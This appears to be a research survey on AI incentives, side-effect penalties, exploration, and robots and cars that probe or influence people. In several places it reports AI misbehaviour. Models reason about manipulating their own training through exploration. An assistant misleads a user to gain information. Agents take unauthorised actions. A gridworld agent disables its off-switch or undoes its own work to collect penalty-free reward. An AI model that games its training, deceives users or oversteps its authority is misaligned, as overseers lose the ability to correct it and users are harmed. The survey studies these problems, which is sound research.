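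An agent can have a reason to control a variable only if, in a causal diagram, arrows lead from its decision to the variable and on to its utility. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a lecturer who wants good test results and is deciding whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects attendance, which affects the results, so the lecturer may have a reason to control attendance. Student illness also affects attendance, but the decision does not affect illness, so the lecturer has no reason to control it. An earlier definition did not require the decision to affect the variable, so it implied that a chess program has an incentive to make its opponent resign at once, even if the program has no way to do so.

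Everitt and colleagues apply the control test to a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect what she clicks, so the system may gain by changing her opinions. The designers could instead reward it for the clicks that a separate model predicts from her original opinions. Changing her opinions would then no longer affect the reward, although the system would still have a reason to recommend posts she would like. The separate model must predict what she would have clicked without the system's influence, so this redesign also depends on a counterfactual.

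The tests cover a single decision, but an assistant that asks a question decides again once it has the answer. A designer can handle this by fixing the later policy and including it in the diagram, so that arrows lead from the question to the answer, from the answer to the later action, and from there to the utility. The control test flags the answer even when the question is honest, because the assistant benefits from an informative reply. The test is more useful when applied to the user's preferences. If the question can change those preferences and they affect the assistant's utility, the assistant may have a reason to change them. The assistant can use the question only to learn about the preferences if no arrow leads from the question to them.

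A missing path rules out an incentive, but a path shows only that one is possible, not how strong it is. These conclusions also depend on the designer having drawn the right arrows. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that these diagrams often leave the agent's developers, or how they evaluate it, implicit. An agent that can influence its evaluation may then have an incentive that the diagram does not show.

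The control test also excludes harms that don't increase the agent's utility, such as the damage to the neighbour's equipment in the motor example. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) adds "impact incentives", which cover an agent's influence on a variable whether that influence helps the agent or is only a side effect.

### Whether an agent will question its own goal

In an assistance game, the assistant benefits from finding out that its current idea of the objective is wrong. By contrast, Evan Hubinger argues in *Exploring safe exploration* that an agent with a settled goal explores only as much as helps it achieve that goal. Suppose an agent trains in small mazes where a green arrow always marks the exit, and learns to look for the arrow. In a larger maze where the arrow is away from the exit, it will search for the arrow rather than try both to find out which one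 its designers wanted.

Hubinger uses "capability exploration" for the search for the arrow and "objective exploration" for a test of what the designers wanted. The value-of-information calculation supports his argument. If the agent's utility depends only on reaching the arrow, information about what the designers wanted can't improve any of its decisions, unless the designers will act on the outcome.

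Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that Hubinger's argument mixed up two kinds of exploration. Training usually consists of many episodes, with a reset after each one. Within an episode, the agent itself may explore. For example, an agent that played the video game Dota 2 learned to check a monster's health because the health varied from game to game. Across episodes, an algorithm written by people does the exploring, for instance by making the agent sometimes act at random, and the agent's own goal does not direct those random actions. Shah also pointed out that an agent uncertain about its objective would explore the objective.

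Hubinger adopted the distinction, agreeing that in ordinary episodic training agents naturally explore within an episode, but designers must deliberately encourage exploration across episodes. This encouragement can work against reward in the current episode, and in the real world it could lead an agent to crash a car to get more data about crashes. Hubinger would like researchers to test which exploration methods gather data that improve an agent's goal and which only help it pursue its existing goal.

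Aray, who worked on the Safety Gym test environments, replied that the boundary between episodes is weak and will probably become obsolete, since people learn without one. Hubinger partly agreed, but said his original problem would then return, because the agent's current goal would by default direct its exploration. Shah suggested asking instead whether the training process rewards the exploration, a question that would still make sense without episodes.

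Hubinger also thinks that an agent that knows it is in training would have its own reasons to explore across episodes. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found in *Exploration Hacking* that current models can reason about changing their exploration to influence training, which makes Hubinger's view more plausible. Shah's point that people's algorithms direct this exploration may therefore not hold for such models.

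Uncertainty about the objective answers Hubinger's argument only for objectives that the assistant considers possible. The assistant has no reason to ask about an objective to which it assigns zero probability, even if that objective is the right one. If it does consider the right objective possible, it has a reason to investigate, but it may do so by misleading the user, as the false list of computers shows.

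## Impact measures: whether penalties on side effects restrain probing

An impact measure penalises an agent for changing the world, or what the agent could achieve in it, relative to a baseline. Designers can use one instead of having the agent learn what its user wants. In the two-step example, adding the third party's harm to the objective made the probe smaller, but only because the designer knew about that harm. Designers hope that an impact measure will also cover harms nobody thought to list.

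Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, write most proposals in the same form:

total reward = task reward − λ × deviation from the baseline.

The designer chooses a baseline state for comparison, such as the one that would exist if the agent had done nothing. The designer also chooses how to measure deviation from that baseline, and a coefficient λ that sets how heavily to penalize it.

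### Three measures of impact

A simple measure is how hard it would be to get back to the baseline state. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, point out that any irreversible change then brings the maximum penalty, so an agent that has broken one vase loses nothing by breaking a hundred. Their own measure, relative reachability, depends on how many states the agent has put out of reach. They define the reachability of state y from state x as

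R(x; y) = max E[γᴺ],

where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y, γ is a discount factor, and the maximum is over policies. If s is the current state and s′ the baseline, the penalty is

(1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0),

where the sum runs over all |S| possible states y. This is the average loss of reachability, and gains don't count.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, use goals instead of states. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the agent n auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most reward the agent could expect under the i-th function if it took action a in state s and then pursued that function as well as possible. In its simplest form, the penalty is

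(1/n) Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

where ∅ means doing nothing. The idea is that wrecking a factory's equipment interferes with many goals, probably including the one the designers should have specified. Increases count as well as decreases because an agent about to be shut down could pursue more goals if it disabled its off-switch. A penalty on decreases alone would not discourage this.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, start from the idea that people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. When the current task ends, the agent receives a bonus of

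β Σ F(i) E[γ^max(Nᵢ(s), Nᵢ(s′))],

where F(i) is the probability of future task i, Nᵢ(s) is the number of steps it would take from state s, and β is a weight. Suppose γ is 0.9 and a future task would take five steps from the baseline. That task contributes 0.9⁵ = 0.59, before weighting, if the agent ends up five steps away or closer, but only 0.43 if it ends up eight steps away. When nothing happens by chance, the bonus creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

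### Choosing a baseline

The most obvious baseline is the agent's starting state, but this penalises changes the agent did not cause. In a test that Krakovna and colleagues designed, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a diner. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so an agent with this baseline takes the dish off the belt to stop the diner from eating it.

Comparing with a world in which the agent never acted solves this problem but can lead the agent to undo its own work, which researchers call offsetting. Suppose an agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt that would otherwise carry it to destruction. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so the agent puts it back on the belt after collecting the reward.

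The stepwise inaction baseline compares each action with doing nothing for that step only, which removes the incentive to offset earlier effects. But if the agent drops a vase from a tall building, the fall is already part of the baseline by the next step. To catch the damage, the designer has to simulate the future both with and without the action. The same applies to a probe whose damage appears late, such as an overload test that weakens a coupling, which then breaks the next day.

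Even with these simulations, the stepwise baseline can miss harm. In a 2020 example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. The agent receives the penalty for the vase when it opens the door, and gains nothing by closing it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend running the baseline from the start of the task.

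Doing nothing can also be dangerous. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, give the example of an agent driving a car that concludes that letting go of the wheel is the least disruptive action. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes an alternative reference point that Kosoy proposed in 2021, the expected performance of an agent that always delegates to the human. This reference point is a standard for how well an agent performs rather than how much it changes its environment.

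### Results in gridworlds and SafeLife

Early tests used gridworlds, in which an agent moves between squares on a small board. In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues counted how often agents took the sushi or caused other side effects. In the box test, the agent could push a box permanently into a corner or take a slightly longer route. In the coin tests, it could trap two or three boxes while collecting coins. The table gives averages per episode.

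| Method | Takes sushi | Breaks vase | Traps box | Two boxes | Three boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reward for being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Too large to compute |
| Future tasks with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Too large to compute |
| Same, approximated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

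The reward for being able to return failed in the last three tests because the agent had to do something irreversible to finish the task, and after that it had none of this reward left to lose.

AUP with a stepwise baseline passed all five gridworld tests in the 2019 study by Turner and colleagues. Relative reachability failed two. Its agent disabled an off-switch in one and put a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt in the other. The researchers attributed these failures to the method's baseline and to the fact that it penalized only decreases in reachability, and expected it to pass if they changed both.

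Wainwright and Eckersley's SafeLife is a much larger environment, in which patterns of cells grow, move and die on a grid under the rules of Conway's Game of Life. The agent earns points for creating or removing certain patterns. Green patterns earn nothing and are often fragile, so the benchmark measures side effects by how much the agent disturbs them. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020), AUP used only one auxiliary reward function, which a neural network derived from random exploration. The table compares AUP with the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

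| Task | Side effects compared with no penalty | Reward compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | Similar |
| Create patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Create patterns amid random growth | 39% | 111% |

A cruder penalty on every changed cell reduced side effects further in some static tasks, but in tasks with random growth it usually left the agent with no reward.

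### The sealed door

These tests are about agents that break things on the way to a goal. Most also let the agent see the whole state of the world, so it has little need to probe. The following invented example extends impact measures to an agent with beliefs.

A prize is behind one of two doors, with equal odds, and the agent can open only one. Before choosing, it has a single chance to break a seal and learn where the prize is. Suppose AUP's only auxiliary goal is to get the prize. If the agent does nothing, it has to guess, so the attainable value is 0.5. If it breaks the seal, the value rises to 1. The penalty is the difference, 0.5, and it is entirely for the knowledge, because the damage to the seal does not affect whether the agent can get the prize.

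Relative reachability over states of the world gives the opposite result. Once the prize's position is fixed, there are six states, because the seal is either whole or broken and the agent has opened the left door, the right door or neither. If the agent leaves the seal alone, it can reach the three states with a whole seal. Breaking the seal puts all three out of reach, so the penalty without discounting is 3/6 = 0.5. The knowledge adds nothing to the penalty, because the agent can open either door without knowing what is behind it.

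The table adds two other actions, and a version of AUP with a second auxiliary goal, to keep the seal whole.

| Action | AUP, prize goal | AUP, prize and seal goals | Relative reachability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look through a window | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Break the seal and look | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Break the seal without looking | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the prize is worth 1, looking gains the agent 0.5. If we count only the penalty for looking, AUP with the prize goal stops the agent from breaking the seal when λ is above 1, but it then also stops the agent from using the window. Relative reachability with the same λ protects the seal and still lets the agent use the window. AUP can do this too if it includes the seal goal and λ is between 2/3 and 2. At least one auxiliary goal must depend on the seal, but the designer doesn't have to think of the seal specifically, since a random reward function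 that gives every state its own value would usually depend on it.

Penalising only decreases would remove AUP's penalty for gaining knowledge, but it would also bring back the problem with the off-switch. Gaining knowledge is also sometimes harmful in itself, yet relative reachability gives a penalty of zero even if the window looks onto someone's private letter.

### Caution and inaction

Caution also restrains an agent's actions, because uncertainty about the effect of an input u adds σ²u² to the expected cost. This term works like an impact penalty with zero input as the baseline and the variance σ² as the coefficient, except that σ² shrinks as the agent learns. If σ² starts at 4, the noise has a variance of 1, and the agent applies an input of 1 at each step, σ² falls to 0.8, then 0.44, then 0.31. An impact penalty of 4u² would stay at 4 at every step.

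Caution also protects only what the objective already includes. If the objective omits damage to a neighbour's equipment and the motor controller is certain that a test will cause it, there is no uncertainty to make the controller cautious. An impact penalty can still apply if the deviation measure includes the damage.

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, derive a similar penalty from uncertainty about the objective. In their model, the designer reveals the true reward function with probability p at each step, and the agent cannot do anything to find out sooner. Until then, it does best to maximise

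R̄(s) − p/(1 − p) × E[V(s^∅) − V(s)],

where R̄ is the average of the possible reward functions, V is the most reward the agent could collect once it knew the true one, and s^∅ is the state that inaction would have produced. The coefficient is 1/9 if p is 0.1 and 1 if p is 0.5. It stays constant because the agent learns nothing until the designer speaks, and then the penalty disappears. Unlike AUP, this formula rewards increases in attainable value, so if it covered beliefs, it would give the agent a bonus for looking behind the seal.

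Most impact measures keep the penalty coefficient λ fixed or change it on a schedule. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) instead raise the coefficient of an AUP-like penalty after each observed loss and lower it after safe steps. Some harm therefore usually has to occur before the coefficient rises.

A large enough penalty coefficient λ stops the agent. In the 2019 gridworlds, reaching the goal ended the episode and cut the attainable value of every auxiliary goal to zero. The scaled penalty was then λ and the reward was 1, so an agent with λ above 1 never reached the goal. In SafeLife, agents with the highest coefficients stopped moving.

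This looks like turn-off, but more information could get a cautious controller moving again, whereas it may make a penalised agent less active. Lindner and colleagues note that in chaotic surroundings almost any action eventually changes a great deal, and that an agent with better predictions recognises more of those changes. They also warn that the useful range of λ may be narrow, so as a designer lowers it step by step, the agent could go straight from inaction to unsafe behaviour.

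### Penalties for language-model agents

AI agents that use email, files and code rarely see the whole state of their environment, so *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) considers existing impact measures difficult to apply to them. Recent work has mostly penalised specific actions or harms instead.

*RLVP* (2026) recommends penalising only actions that a program can verify, and pairing each penalty with credit for a safe alternative. Compared with training on outcomes alone, this cut destructive actions to a sixth, and the agent issued more productive commands. The penalty in *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) involved more of a trade-off. Agents could do each other favours that sometimes harmed an absent team. The penalty reduced the rate of harm in these risky favours from 43.9% to 24.1%, but it also reduced the share of favours that agents granted from 77.5% to 70.5%.

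Many harms come from too little information-gathering. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on email, calendar and ticket tasks. The models took unauthorised actions in 38.8% of runs with ambiguous instructions and 8.4% of other runs. Asking the user a question might have prevented some of these actions.

Ordinary training can make agents check even less. In *TAP*, Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained three open models on tasks where acting directly usually works, but a hidden hazard occasionally makes it disastrous. A check, such as a call to a verification tool, reveals the hazard but has a small downside. They used GRPO, a common training method that compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces the better ones. After training, Qwen3-8B caused harm in 99.7% of hazardous episodes on one benchmark, up from 91.6%, and in 86.3% on another, up from 31.2%.

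Multiplying the penalty for harm by 4 or 8 did not restore the checks. GRPO divides scores by their spread within each group of attempts, which cancels most of the increase. Suppose six attempts act directly and score 1, one checks first and scores 0.9, and one causes harm and scores −10. The standardised scores are 0.38, 0.35 and −2.65. If the harmful attempt scores −80 instead, the standardised scores become 0.38, 0.37 and −2.65, so acting directly still scores higher than checking.

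Dong and colleagues' own method gives much more weight to the worst attempts in each group. Qwen3-8B's harm rate fell to 66.5% on the first benchmark and zero on the second, and the model completed nearly as many safe tasks as it did with GRPO, or more. OLMo-3-7B's harm rate fell less on the first benchmark, from 84.8% before training to 81.6%. An impact penalty that applied to gaining knowledge, as AUP's does in the sealed-door example, would give an agent another reason not to check.

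### Learning which actions do harm

An impact penalty can restrain an agent only from causing effects that the agent predicts. The agent may have to take an untried action to find out what it does, and any harm then occurs before the penalty can prevent it. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) describes such gaps in an agent's model as inevitable in complex environments.

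In the 2018 gridworlds, Krakovna and colleagues had agents start with random actions and estimate reachability from the moves they had already made. The agents initially treated all other states as unreachable, so they received no penalty for closing off unexplored ones. In SafeLife, the AUP agent acted at random for 100,000 steps, and the penalty took effect only after 1.1 million. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that such an agent can still make serious mistakes during training. Krakovna and colleagues treat safe exploration as a separate problem from side effects, because an impact measure removes the incentive for harm from the reward, while safe exploration prevents harm during learning. An agent that keeps learning after deployment faces both problems.

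An agent can make its mistakes in simulation, where they do no real damage. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) trained a separate safety agent on SafeLife's side-effect signal and reused it across tasks. For agents that use software, *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes ToolEmu, a system in which a language model imitates the tools so that risky actions can be found without real consequences. But an agent cannot learn from a simulator to avoid damaging things the simulator leaves out, such as a neighbour's equipment.

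An agent can also learn from what people have already done. Lindner and colleagues describe a method that assumes people have arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. If a busy room contains unbroken vases, people have probably taken care to avoid them, so the agent should too. People can also demonstrate safe behaviour. Neither method requires the agent to experiment, but Krakovna and colleagues doubt that an agent can reliably learn a general rule from human oversight unless that oversight covers a wide variety of situations.

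Lindner and colleagues suggest that an agent should consult the designer when the impact penalty is high, instead of doing nothing. Training on bad examples may not be enough to teach this, since none of the agents trained in *Small agents should know what their tools do* learned to ask when it was unclear which contact the user meant.

*Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) describes a method in which a simulated robot asks a person about the side effects of its actions. The robot first assumes that none of its actions have side effects. It groups similar situations, asks more often about groups where its predictions have been wrong, and chooses a form of question by weighing the expected information against the person's effort and the chance of an answer. It then turns the answers into penalties of 0, 5 or 10 for no, mild or severe side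 effects.

Some of the robot's questions are safe, such as asking a person to approve an action before taking it. The robot can also ask for feedback by carrying out its usual plan while a person watches and corrects it, but this can cause the very harm it needs to learn to avoid. Anand and Saisubramanian assume that feedback is immediate and accurate. If a correction comes late, the robot might, for example, break a vase before learning to avoid it.

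## Experiments with people: robots that probe human drivers

A self-driving car that has to change lanes may lack information about whether the driver in the next lane is paying attention. It can test this by edging towards her lane and measuring whether she slows down. She has not agreed to the test, and if she is looking at her phone she may not react in time.

In *Information Gathering Actions Over Human Internal State*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) designed a car that plans such probes itself and tested it on people in a driving simulator. Most earlier methods learned passively.

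### How the car chooses a probe

The car keeps a probability b(φ) for each possible state φ of the driver, in this case attentive or distracted. After the car takes action u and the driver responds with action v, the car updates its belief by Bayes' rule:

b′(φ) ∝ b(φ) × P(v | x, u, φ),

where x is the position, heading and speed of both cars. The car plans a few steps ahead to maximise the expected total of

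H(b) − H(b′) + λ × r,

where H is entropy, so that H(b) − H(b′) is the information gain. The car's ordinary reward r includes avoiding collisions, and λ is a weight that Sadigh and colleagues set by experiment.

The car needs a model of the driver to predict her response. Sadigh and colleagues assumed that she also maximises a reward, and that an action becomes exponentially less likely as its reward falls. They estimated this reward from people's driving in a simulator. They then manually reduced the weight on avoiding collisions to represent a distracted driver.

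Suppose the car starts with even odds that the driver is attentive or distracted, which is an entropy of 1 bit. If it stays in its lane, both kinds of driver carry on and it learns nothing. If it nudges towards the driver's lane, an attentive driver slows down 90% of the time and a distracted one 20% of the time. The expected entropy after the nudge is 0.60 bits, so the expected information gain is 0.40 bits. The car nudges if λ times the expected loss of ordinary reward is less than 0.40. It accepts a loss of up to 0.40 when λ is 1, and up to 4 when λ is 0.1.

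The car can accept losses, including a higher risk of collision, in return for information. As with any exploration bonus, the reward for information is just as large when the car doesn't need to change lanes.

Sadigh and colleagues tried the method in three situations. On a highway, the car nudged into the lane of a driver beside it, or braked in front of a driver behind it. At an intersection, it inched forward to test whether the other driver would slow down. A passive version of the car only avoided collisions and updated its estimate of the driver from what it observed. With simulated drivers who behaved exactly as the model assumes, the active car's estimates were more accurate in all three situations. The passive car sometimes classified distracted drivers as attentive, or the reverse.

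### The simulator study

Eight people aged 21 to 26, six men and two women, then drove in a two-dimensional simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Each person met both the active and the passive car twice, once while paying attention to the road and once while playing a game on a phone. These four conditions came in a balanced order.

Averaged over both versions of the car, the estimated probability that a driver was attentive was 0.66 for attentive drivers and 0.34 for distracted ones. The active car separated the two groups better than the passive car did, giving attentive drivers a higher probability and distracted drivers a lower one. This interaction between the type of car and the driver's state was very large (F = 1,444.8). An F value this large from eight people probably reflects the many readings taken during each drive. It is little evidence of how well the method would work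 on older or less experienced drivers.

The active car also behaved differently once it had evidence that a driver was distracted. It moved back into its own lane, braked less sharply, or stopped at the intersection and reversed to make room. Sadigh and colleagues attribute this to the collision term in the car's reward.

Backing off limits the danger, but the car has to start the probe to find out whether it should back off. Most of the remaining risk probably falls on the drivers least able to respond. Suppose one driver in ten is distracted, and a nudge causes a crash once in 1,000 times with a distracted driver and once in 100,000 with an attentive one. Distracted drivers would then be involved in about 92% of the crashes.

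### Harms the study did not measure

The study's only outcome measure was the probability the car assigned to the driver being attentive. Sadigh and colleagues plotted the paths and speeds of both cars, but they did not measure how much risk the probes imposed or ask the drivers whether they felt uncomfortable. Each situation involved only two cars, so the study could not show effects on other traffic. If a car brakes to test the driver behind it, for example, the next driver back may have to brake too.

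They acknowledge that they did not test whether people accept being probed, and that people might not always react well to it. They also assume that the driver's state stays fixed, but probing might make a defensive driver more aggressive, in which case the car would have helped cause the behaviour it was trying to measure.

Later work gives some support to this concern. In a simulator study, *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*, Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues (2026) found that people drove significantly differently depending on whether an automated car yielded, refused to yield or responded to them. A driver's reaction to a car that pushes in may therefore be a poor guide to how she would react to one that waits.

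The same problem arises when a car tests its own driver. Feng (2026), in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, describes a car that approaches roadworks and asks its driver to stop watching a film and look ahead. The driver glances up and says she is ready, but she may have understood the situation or may only be doing what the car asked. Feng also points out that a useful question can take up attention the driver needs for the manoeuvre.

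### Implicit dual control and safety shields

In *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Human-Robot Interaction*, Hu and Fisac (2022) replaced the separate reward for information with implicit dual control, using a scenario tree.

They compared this implicit planner with four others, including one with Sadigh and colleagues' information term, and ran 100 simulated trials of each planner at each setting. The implicit planner's collision rate stayed below 15% even at its least cautious setting. The planner with the information term also kept collisions low, but it consistently did worse on the driving objective.

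Failing to probe was sometimes dangerous. In one trial, the other driver's preferred lane changed after six seconds. The implicit planner had approached along the middle of the road, which gave it a better estimate of her preference. It turned sharply out of her way, but all the planners that did not probe collided with her. In another trial, one of those planners stayed behind a driver for the full ten seconds, although she would have made room.

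All the drivers were simulated with the same game-theoretic method that the implicit planner used to predict them, so real people would probably be harder to predict. The limits on harm were also soft, because the planner could violate its safety constraints and incur a penalty.

A shield is a stricter limit: a separate program that overrides the car's plan with a safe fallback manoeuvre when a collision is imminent. Hu, Nakamura and Fisac (2021), in *SHARP*, designed a planner that anticipates these overrides and tries to avoid needing them. They tested the planner, which did not probe, in simulated traffic with human trajectories from a dataset published by the self-driving company Waymo.

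*Active Uncertainty Reduction for Safe and Efficient Interaction Planning* (Hu, Isele and colleagues, 2023) combined the shield with implicit dual control. In a demonstration with one-tenth-scale cars, one car tried to overtake another. When the overtaking car anticipated overrides but did not probe, it was too cautious to overtake. When it probed without anticipating overrides, it drove aggressively and triggered emergency overrides in near misses. Doing both gave a better balance of safety and efficiency.

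The other car in these tests was also autonomous, and the researchers had programmed it to make way when the first car came close. The tests therefore show that the shield and the probes can work together, but not how people would respond. A shield that prevents every collision can still allow near misses, and a frightened driver might swerve into someone else. The shield's guarantee also holds only if the limits it assumes on the other vehicle's movement are correct.

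### From learning about drivers to influencing them

A car that can predict how a driver will react to it can also try to change what she does. Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, extended the 2016 work to do this. Their car can try to make a person switch lanes, or it can reverse at an intersection so that the other driver goes first. They also found that active estimation improved the car's efficiency.

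*Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (Wang, Lyu and Dolan, 2023) presents a car that first probes a driver and then uses the result to influence her. The car chooses the probe that it expects to change its current belief the most. In one simulation, it drives at 20 metres per second in front of a driver who would prefer 25. After 50 seconds, a passive car estimated her preferred speed at 19.86, about as fast as she was already going. The active car alternated five seconds of observation with five seconds of probing, and reached an estimate of 23.56.

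The active car then braked to block the driver, so she moved into the faster lane. Her speed rose by about 20%. Unlike the 2016 study, this one also measured the effect on other traffic. On average, the manoeuvre caused each surrounding car to speed up and slow down by a total of 15.68 metres per second.

In a second simulation, a lane was about to end and the car had to open a gap for the driver behind it. The passive car estimated that the driver needed a gap of 109 metres, while the active car estimated 48 metres. Real cars on a US highway leave about 42 metres on average at similar speeds. Because the active car opened a smaller gap, the surrounding cars had to speed up and slow down 38% less than with the passive car. Probing one driver can therefore reduce the disturbance to others, at least if the car would otherwise have acted on a bad estimate.

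All the drivers in both simulations were modeled with a standard formula for how cars follow one another. The formula does not represent annoyance at a car that keeps changing speed. The autonomous car's only safeguard against causing harm was a safety term in its objective, and the researchers chose the term's weight by experiment.

### Probing groups of people

*Internal State Estimation in Groups via Active Information Gathering* (Ji, Pan and colleagues, 2025) applied information gain to crowds of pedestrians. The simulated robot estimates people's personalities from how they move, and its objective adds up the information gain over everyone it can observe. The robot tends to approach strangers because it has the most to learn about them.

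In simulation, probing reduced the error in the robot's estimates by an average of 29.2% compared with passive observation, and reduced its remaining uncertainty by 79.9%. The probing robot achieved this by coming close to people much more often. With one person in a ring-shaped space, it had 2,029 close encounters and the passive robot had 82. With 100 people, when even a passive robot has many chances to learn, the two robots observed similar numbers of encounters and the difference in accuracy was much smaller.

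Twenty adults then played a computer game in which each steered a dot through a crowd of other dots. The researchers did not tell them that one of the dots might be a robot. The robot's estimates of the players correlated moderately (0.47) with their results on a personality questionnaire. It sorted 70% of the players correctly into two broad types; always guessing the more common type would have been right for 55%.

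Afterwards, 16 of the 20 players (80%) said that none of the other dots had behaved unacceptably. This is weak evidence for Ji and colleagues' conclusion that their method keeps people comfortable. The question covered every other dot in the game, not just the robot, and the researchers did not ask it of a comparison group that had played with a passive robot. They had also made the robot less active than in the simulations, and the players were in no physical danger.

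For a second study, with seven autistic participants aged 9 to 20 and eight neurotypical participants aged 10 to 16, they added a limit on contact. The weight on information gain was

max(0, 1 − m/M),

where M is a fixed threshold and m measures recent contact. At each step, m rises by 2 if the robot is close to the player and otherwise falls by 0.3, but never below zero. If M were 100, for example, 50 consecutive steps of close contact would reduce the weight to zero, and the robot would need about 333 steps at a distance to restore it fully.

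This rule limits how much the robot can probe one person, even if it still has a lot to learn about her. None of the autistic participants had an emotional outburst or became impatient, although the study did not include a version without the limit.

The information a robot gathers may also be sensitive. The robot's estimates differed between the two groups, and Ji and colleagues hope to use the method to help diagnose autism. To protect privacy in crowds, they suggest discarding individual estimates and keeping only the proportion of people with each personality type.

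### Risk limits on probing

A designer can also limit how bad the worst outcomes of a probe may be. *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (Chakravarty, Dolan and Lyu, 2026) does this with conditional value-at-risk, the average penalty over the worst outcomes. The car simulates 100 possible futures and averages the penalties of the five worst. It may take an action only if this average stays below a set limit.

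They ran 500 trials of merging and 500 at an intersection without signals, all with simulated drivers who responded predictably. The car succeeded in 96% of the merges and 94% of the crossings, compared with 92% and 88% for the best of three other methods. It also merged in about 2 seconds, while the others took 5 to 7. But it left smaller gaps to other vehicles, averaging 7.6 metres in merges, compared with 8.1 to 9.8 for the others.

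Chakravarty and colleagues call the smaller gaps deliberate and safe. The other driver might disagree, and the researchers measured comfort only from the car's own motion. At the intersection, the car's small forward movements also signaled that it would go first, so the other driver yielded. In dense, fast traffic, the car sometimes mispredicted aggressive drivers' behavior and crashed. The risk limit could not prevent these crashes because it depends on the same predictions.

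Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu (2026), in *When to Probe and When to Act*, make the safety margin wider when the car is less certain about the driver. If σ² is the variance of the car's belief about how aggressive she is, the required margin increases by κσ², where κ is a constant. They also prove a limit on what probing can cost. Apart from errors in the optimisation, the planned cost rises by at most

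λσ² / (1 + σ²)

compared with the best plan that ignores information, where λ is now the weight on information. If λ is 2, this limit is 1 when the variance is 1, and 0.4 when the variance has fallen to 0.25. The limit does not cover discomfort or any other harm outside the objective.

They compared their method with four others, which they re-implemented for the same simulated driving tasks. Each method had 500 runs per task.

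| Method | Collisions, merging | Collisions, intersection | Success, merging | Success, intersection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk limit without probing | 3.2% | 3.8% | 85.6% | 82.6% |
| Information gain with fixed safety constraints | 3.0% | 3.2% | 86.6% | 84.4% |
| Dual control that anticipates a shield | 1.6% | 1.6% | 91.4% | 90.4% |
| Dual control by random sampling | 1.4% | 1.6% | 92.6% | 91.6% |
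| Margin that widens with uncertainty | 1.2% | 1.4% | 94.6% | 93.2% |

The information-gain method, from Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, had 15 collisions in 500 merges, and the method without probing had 16. Adding probes with fixed safety constraints therefore made little difference to safety in that task. The last three methods had between six and eight collisions each, so these runs cannot show which of them is safest.

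In a further 2,880 runs, the researchers removed parts of their controller. The version with the fewest collisions used a fixed risk margin and did not probe. It collided in 0.5% of runs, compared with 0.9% for the full controller and 2.1% for a version that probed without adapting its margin. But it took an average of 7.9 seconds, compared with 5.6 for the full controller, and succeeded in 86.7% of runs instead of 92.9%. In these simulations, probing mainly helped the car complete more manoeuvres and complete them sooner, while the other driver shared the risk of a collision.

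## Deployed systems: what information gathering does to websites and users

A self-driving car probes one driver at a time, while a large website can test hundreds of thousands of people in a week and AI agents can send millions of requests to other people's servers. Only some of this is probing in the dual-control sense. For example, a program that copies every page it can reach is only collecting data, though the copying can still do harm.

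### The Facebook emotion experiment

For a week in January 2012, Facebook hid some posts from the News Feeds of 689,003 people. The News Feed is Facebook's selection of posts by a user's friends. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock were testing whether emotions spread between people who read each other's posts without interacting directly (*Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, 2014).

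Software classified a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one word from a list of positive or negative words. In one group, each positive post had a 10% to 90% chance, depending on the user, of being hidden on a given viewing. In a second group, the same applied to negative posts. Each group had a control group in which a similar share of posts was hidden at random. Hidden posts stayed on the pages of the friends who wrote them.

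About 155,000 people in each of the four groups wrote something that week. The table compares what they wrote with the control groups' posts.

| Posts hidden | Share of positive words | Share of negative words | Total words written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Down 0.1 percentage points | Up 0.04 points | 96.7% of control |
| Negative | Up 0.06 points | Down 0.07 points | 99.7% of control |

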